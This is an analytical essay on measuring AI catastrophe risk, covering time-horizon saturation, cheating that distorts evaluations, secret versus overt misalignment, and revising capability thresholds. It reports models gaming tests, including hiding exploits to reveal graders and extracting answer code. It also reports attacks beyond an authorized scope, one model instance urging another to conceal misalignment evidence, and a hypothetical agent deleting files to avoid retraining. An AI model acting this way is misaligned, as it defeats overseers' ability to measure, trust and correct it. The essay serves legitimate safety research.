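The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks in the 90-minute to 3-hour range, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

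Horizons also vary widely with the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software tasks. A long software horizon is therefore weak evidence about stealth or persuasion, and a threshold that covers those abilities needs separate tests for them.

METR now warns that horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, relaying a report in The Decoder, says this is because only 5 of the 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or longer. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Five tasks are too few to narrow that interval much. If a model solved three of them, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

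How much saturation matters depends on where the capability threshold is. If a misaligned model meets the definition at a time horizon of 8 hours, the Mythos result is good evidence that the model is above the threshold. If the threshold is 24 hours, the result leaves the question open, and no developer could use it to argue that the model is below. Saturation therefore first weakens arguments that a model lacks dangerous capability.

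The estimates near the edge may also be too high. METR (2026) reported that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans could be inflating the 50 percent horizons of the most capable models. One approach suggested a reduction of about 30 percent, although METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60 percent. A 16-hour horizon would fall to about 11 hours with a 30 percent reduction and to about 6 hours with a 60 percent reduction.

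To stay ahead of the problem, METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. Its warning about the 16-hour limit came less than four months later, in May, which was sooner than the earlier trend would have predicted. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put o3's horizon at about 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months, though it noted that progress might have accelerated. At that rate, going from 110 minutes to 16 hours would take about 22 months, but METR added Mythos Preview to its chart 13 months after adding o3 in April 2025.

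Something similar happened with an ability closer to stealth, which is solving tasks without writing out any reasoning that a monitor could read. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra came close to saturating its tests in 2026, and puts the model's time horizon on such tasks somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour. The same researchers had earlier predicted that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, so even the low end of this wide range is above the level they had expected two years later.

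Tests of misalignment can saturate too, because a test can't measure further improvement once a model's failure rate reaches zero. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Astra sometimes attacked out-of-scope targets in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. OpenAI had built its test around one known failure, and a model that no longer fails in that way can still fail in others.

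### When cheating changes the capability score

To apply the combined definition, an analyst must be able to judge a model's abilities and aims separately. METR (2026) found this difficult when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

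The horizon depended on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard method puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. So the rule for handling cheating affects how models rank against each other as well as how capable each one looks.

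Counting cheating as failure is the right choice for a developer who wants to know whether a model can do honest work, but it is dangerous when testing for the combined state because it makes misbehaving models look less capable. Suppose a model could solve 70 percent of a set of long tasks honestly but cheats in 40 percent of its attempts, whatever the task. Its score is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. If the threshold is 50 percent, the model falls below it because it cheats, while an equally able honest model is above it. Unlike sandbagging, this can happen without the model intending to look weak.

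Counting cheating as success can overstate a model's capability, since copying an answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. Discarding the cheating attempts also affects the estimate, because it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

A better method is to record each cheating attempt separately under three headings: the ability the task was meant to measure, hacking ability, and misalignment. Under the first, the attempt counts as missing data, and the testers should close the loophole and run the task again. Under hacking ability, it may count as a success, since finding a flaw in a test environment is close to what a model would have to do to escape from one. Under misalignment, it counts as an attempt whether or not it worked. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the repeat runs should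 also state clearly what the model may not do.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgment is sensible, but part of the evidence now comes from the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve the post, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

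Limited capability can also look like misalignment. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model built for long tasks that tended to take unwanted actions without permission, partly because OpenAI's models remembered instructions less well as a session went on. Training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. An agent that has forgotten a prohibition will break it without pursuing a hidden aim. Analysts should therefore judge misalignment over sessions as long as those in real use and check whether a reminder stops the behaviour. If it does, they should classify the behaviour as a malfunction.

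### Misalignment that changes in kind

Even if P(M) stayed constant, the misaligned models of 2028 might fail in different ways from those of 2026. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether models' errors become more systematic or less coherent as they improve. They gave models the same problem repeatedly and split the error into bias, which recurs in the same direction each time, and variance, which changes between attempts. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

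Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, in all the tasks and leading models they measured. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but they were less coherent in several settings, especially on hard tasks. The researchers expect failures of future AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

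If they are right, some of the risk will move out of the combined state and into the separate estimate for malfunctions, because a model that changes direction at random will struggle to carry out a sabotage plan with fifty steps. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and it can rise while systematic error remains serious. Suppose a small model has an error of 40 units, 30 from bias and 10 from variance, so its incoherence is 25 percent. A larger model has an error of 10 units, 4 from bias and 6 from variance, so its incoherence is 60 percent. The larger model still errs in the same direction often enough to matter if that direction is toward disabling its monitors. The tests also could not include a model that was waiting for a better opportunity, because its errors would not appear until then.

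METR found that Sol's faults, which included concealing misbehaviour, were fairly overt. This gave METR some reassurance, because if OpenAI was catching these faults, it would probably also catch systematic power-seeking. But METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had reported an incident in which one instance of the model tried to instruct another to conceal evidence of misalignment.

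An example with invented numbers shows that this worry is consistent, even though it seems to imply that no result could be reassuring. In it, an analyst thinks a new model could be aligned, openly misaligned or secretly misaligned. The model then shows no misbehaviour in months of testing.

| Kind of model | Probability before | Chance of a clean record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 60% | 90% | 90.4% |
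| Openly misaligned | 35% | 5% | 2.9% |
| Secretly misaligned | 5% | 80% | 6.7% |

The clean record lowers the probability of misalignment, P(M), from 40 percent to under 10, but most of what remains is now secret misalignment. If an openly misaligned model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a secretly misaligned one has a 2 percent chance, the risk of catastrophe is almost unchanged, at 1.35 in 1,000 before the testing and 1.37 in 1,000 after it.

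An analyst who expects such a change should split misalignment into kinds and estimate each separately, as with bands of capability. It also helps to record the circumstances of each failure, not just the number of failures. An agent that deletes files in 5 runs out of 100, for no visible reason, may be malfunctioning. If the files could have led to its retraining in all 5 runs, the deletions suggest that the agent has an aim.

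### The burden of argument after inability

While models were clearly weak, developers and evaluators could leave most of these questions open. In late 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, with a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes and no critical changes in its design or training. METR's Sol evaluation still concentrated on capability, because METR thought that current models' limited capability did more than their alignment to reduce the risk of catastrophic loss of control. It expects alignment to become increasingly important. Google DeepMind's argument from inability for Gemini likewise holds only while models remain weak.

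Once a model is above the threshold, the developer has to show that it is probably aligned, that safeguards would stop it if it isn't, or some mixture of both. The earlier limit was a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per model. If a capable misaligned model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the developer must show that P(M given C) is no more than 0.1 percent to meet that limit. If better safeguards cut the 1 percent to 0.1 percent, P(M given C) can be as high as 1 percent.

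Behavioural tests are a slow way to bring the probability down to 0.1 percent. Suppose the analyst starts at 20 percent, and aligned models pass an audit 95 percent of the time. If capable misaligned models pass 40 percent of the time, the developer needs seven clean, independent audits. If they pass 90 percent of the time, it needs 103. Real audits are far from independent, so the number needed is probably higher in both cases.

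OpenAI has begun to describe what the heavier burden would involve. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

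The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, several of which protect the evidence. Developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat in training. They should track whether models recognize tests, and stop further progress if recognition reaches a set level. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might learn to hide its intentions. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

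According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the case, and each should be able to veto the run. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including any training data it generated or work it graded. Tracing would help with a weak model corrupting its successor, which capability tests on the weak model would miss.

The guidelines cover training but not internal or external deployment. Asking for a safety case for training is reasonable when a model can attack outside systems while being trained, but deployment still needs a safety case that addresses the combination of misalignment and dangerous capability.

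OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) partly fills the gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. As a model gains wider access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. This order is hard to avoid, since a useful product can't stay isolated. But it means the developer relies most on the evidence about alignment when the model has the greatest opportunity to do harm.

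Evidence about alignment can already determine whether a developer releases a model, as it did for GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision is harder when a model does *better* than its predecessor on alignment tests, because the developer has to know whether the improvement is real.

### Reactors without a core to damage

Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem when engineers proposed reactors that the concept of core damage did not fit. In some molten-salt designs, the fuel is uranium dissolved in a hot liquid, so melted fuel is normal, and there is no water level to fall. Radioactive material may also collect in tanks and gas systems outside the core, so a dangerous release could begin there.

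In Regulatory Guide 1.233 (2020), the NRC accepts a method for such reactors that the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, had set out in NEI 18-04 (2019). The method is "technology-inclusive", meaning it doesn't depend on a particular design. Analysts estimate how often each accident sequence would occur and what radiation dose it would give a person at the edge of the site over 30 days. They compare the two numbers with a curve on which larger doses must be rarer. The curve passes through 25 rem (a unit of dose) at a frequency of 100 per million plant-years, and through 750 rem, which could well be fatal, at 0.5 per million.

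Each sequence can be acceptable on its own while the total risk is too high, so the method also adds up the risks from all sequences. The average risk of early death for people within a mile of the site should not exceed 0.5 per million plant-years, and the risk of fatal cancer within ten miles should not exceed 2 per million. Both limits derive from the NRC's safety goals.

The NRC kept core damage as the surrogate for water-cooled reactors, which it suits, so decades of estimates remain comparable. For the new designs, it chose a measure closer to the harm instead of stretching the term "core damage" to cover liquid fuel. Analysts of those designs therefore have to trace each accident sequence all the way to a dose outside the plant, which they could avoid when they used core damage.

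AI risk analysts can copy the first half of this more easily than the second. Physics lets analysts estimate the radiation dose from a damaged reactor, but they have no comparable way to estimate the number of deaths from a misaligned model. Jackson and colleagues note that classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, which general-purpose AI makes very difficult. As a partial substitute, analysts could measure what a hostile model could achieve against a reference set of defences, such as how many hours a company would need to regain control in an exercise. A result of twenty hours would mean much the same thing whether the model used hacking, persuasion or some ability that nobody had listed.

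### Four ways to revise the threshold

The main remedies differ in what they do to the record.

| Remedy | As models improve | Comparisons over time |
|---|---|---|
| Several tiers | Models move up, and analysts add a tier at the top | They survive, because the tiers still add up to the old count |
| Dated threshold with scheduled review | The threshold changes on set dates | They break at each change unless the old and new versions overlap |
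| Threshold tied to current defences | The threshold rises or falls with the defences | They mix changes in models with changes in defences |
| Graded scale | Each model gets a weight instead of a yes or no | They survive if analysts can recalculate past years |

Adding tiers is the simplest fix for a threshold that every model passes. In the four-year example, a single threshold gives an expected 2 models in both year 3 and year 4. With two tiers, the expected count in the lower tier falls from 1.6 to 0.4 between those years, while the count in the upper tier rises from 0.4 to 1.6. This shows the shift toward danger without relying on the catastrophe probabilities. However, the top tier has no upper limit, so every model will eventually reach it, as happened with the single threshold. Analysts should define the next tier before any model reaches the current top one.

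Scheduled reviews reduce the risk that nobody remembers to update the definition. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and that it reviews its governance framework at least once a year. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. This requirement may matter more than the scheduled dates because, at the pace implied by the rise from o3 to Mythos Preview, horizons nearly triple in six months and grow about sevenfold in a year.

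Revising a threshold requires measuring some models under both the old and new versions. METR's practice is a good example. When it enlarged its task suite, it remeasured recent leading models with the new tasks, and it still publishes the old series beside the new one. It also keeps a dated log of changes, including a statistical mistake that it corrected in March 2026. Without such a log, readers could mistake a correction to the analysis for a model crossing a threshold.

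A threshold tied to current defences accounts for improvements in security, but a fall in the count could mean either safer models or stronger defences. Reporting the count against both a fixed set of defences and the current set would separate the two. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could also move, rising as human abilities grow and as confidence in safety techniques increases. That may suit a policy, but if the threshold for counting rose with confidence, the count would fall whenever developers became more optimistic.

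A named model can also serve as the reference. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI applied a monitoring rule to "models of Sol capability or higher". OpenAI's staff can apply this rule easily because they can compare a new model with Sol directly, but it is much less useful to outsiders. METR, for example, could not say whether Sol's horizon was closer to 11 hours or 270.

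A graded scale removes the threshold. The analyst multiplies each deployed model's probability of being misaligned by a weight for its capability, then sums the results into an index. The index can't saturate as long as the underlying capability measure keeps rising. But the weights are conditional probabilities of catastrophe, so using them fully reintroduces the circularity that a surrogate was meant to limit. Coarse relative weights are more defensible because the analyst doesn't have to decide whether the lower band's risk is 0.2 percent or 0.02 percent. If the upper band in the example counts ten times as much as the lower, the index rises from 5.6 in year 3 to 16.4 in year 4.

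OpenAI's candidate for a common scale is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 25 percent has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 50 percent has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of "model IQ" and wants to use it alongside other evaluations.

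Perplexity changes smoothly, so it can show progress after a pass-or-fail test has saturated. But by itself it is a poor basis for defining the combined state. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. And two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in stealth or in the tools they can use. OpenAI itself proposes that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor a model, which is more closely related to the danger.

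Tiers with fixed definitions are the best default, with a review at least every six months and an earlier one after any surprise. Analysts can add a graded index calculated from the same counts.

### When to retire a threshold

A test is saturated when its tasks have become too easy to show whether a model is above the threshold. Testers should then replace the tasks and keep the threshold. If the tasks still show this, and every new model is above the threshold, the threshold may be obsolete and need to be retired.

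The decision should depend on how much risk would drop out of the count. An analyst can replace an old threshold with a higher one when the models between the two contribute little of the estimated risk, for example less than 5 percent. In the four-year example, the lower band contributes 29 percent of the risk in year 3, so the old threshold has to stay. In year 4 it contributes 2.4 percent, so the analyst can retire the old threshold. The calculation requires only the relative danger of the two bands, but each band's danger should reflect the number of models in use as well as the danger of each model. Widespread use of cheap models in the lower band could push its share back up.

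Two further conditions would prevent a premature change. First, testers need a working test at the higher threshold that places some existing models clearly below it and could place a stronger model above it. Second, analysts should publish counts under both the old and new thresholds for at least a year, and keep publishing the old count for as long as the data allow. Developers would have to keep retired models available so that testers can run the new test on them.

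A threshold should never be changed just because it has become expensive or embarrassing. A company whose next model is about to cross a threshold has a reason to judge it outdated, so someone else should make the decision. Jackson and colleagues call for institutions that can maintain and update risk models. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027. That body could keep the definitions and a record of changes to them, but if the three companies also control its votes, raising a threshold should require approval from outside the industry.
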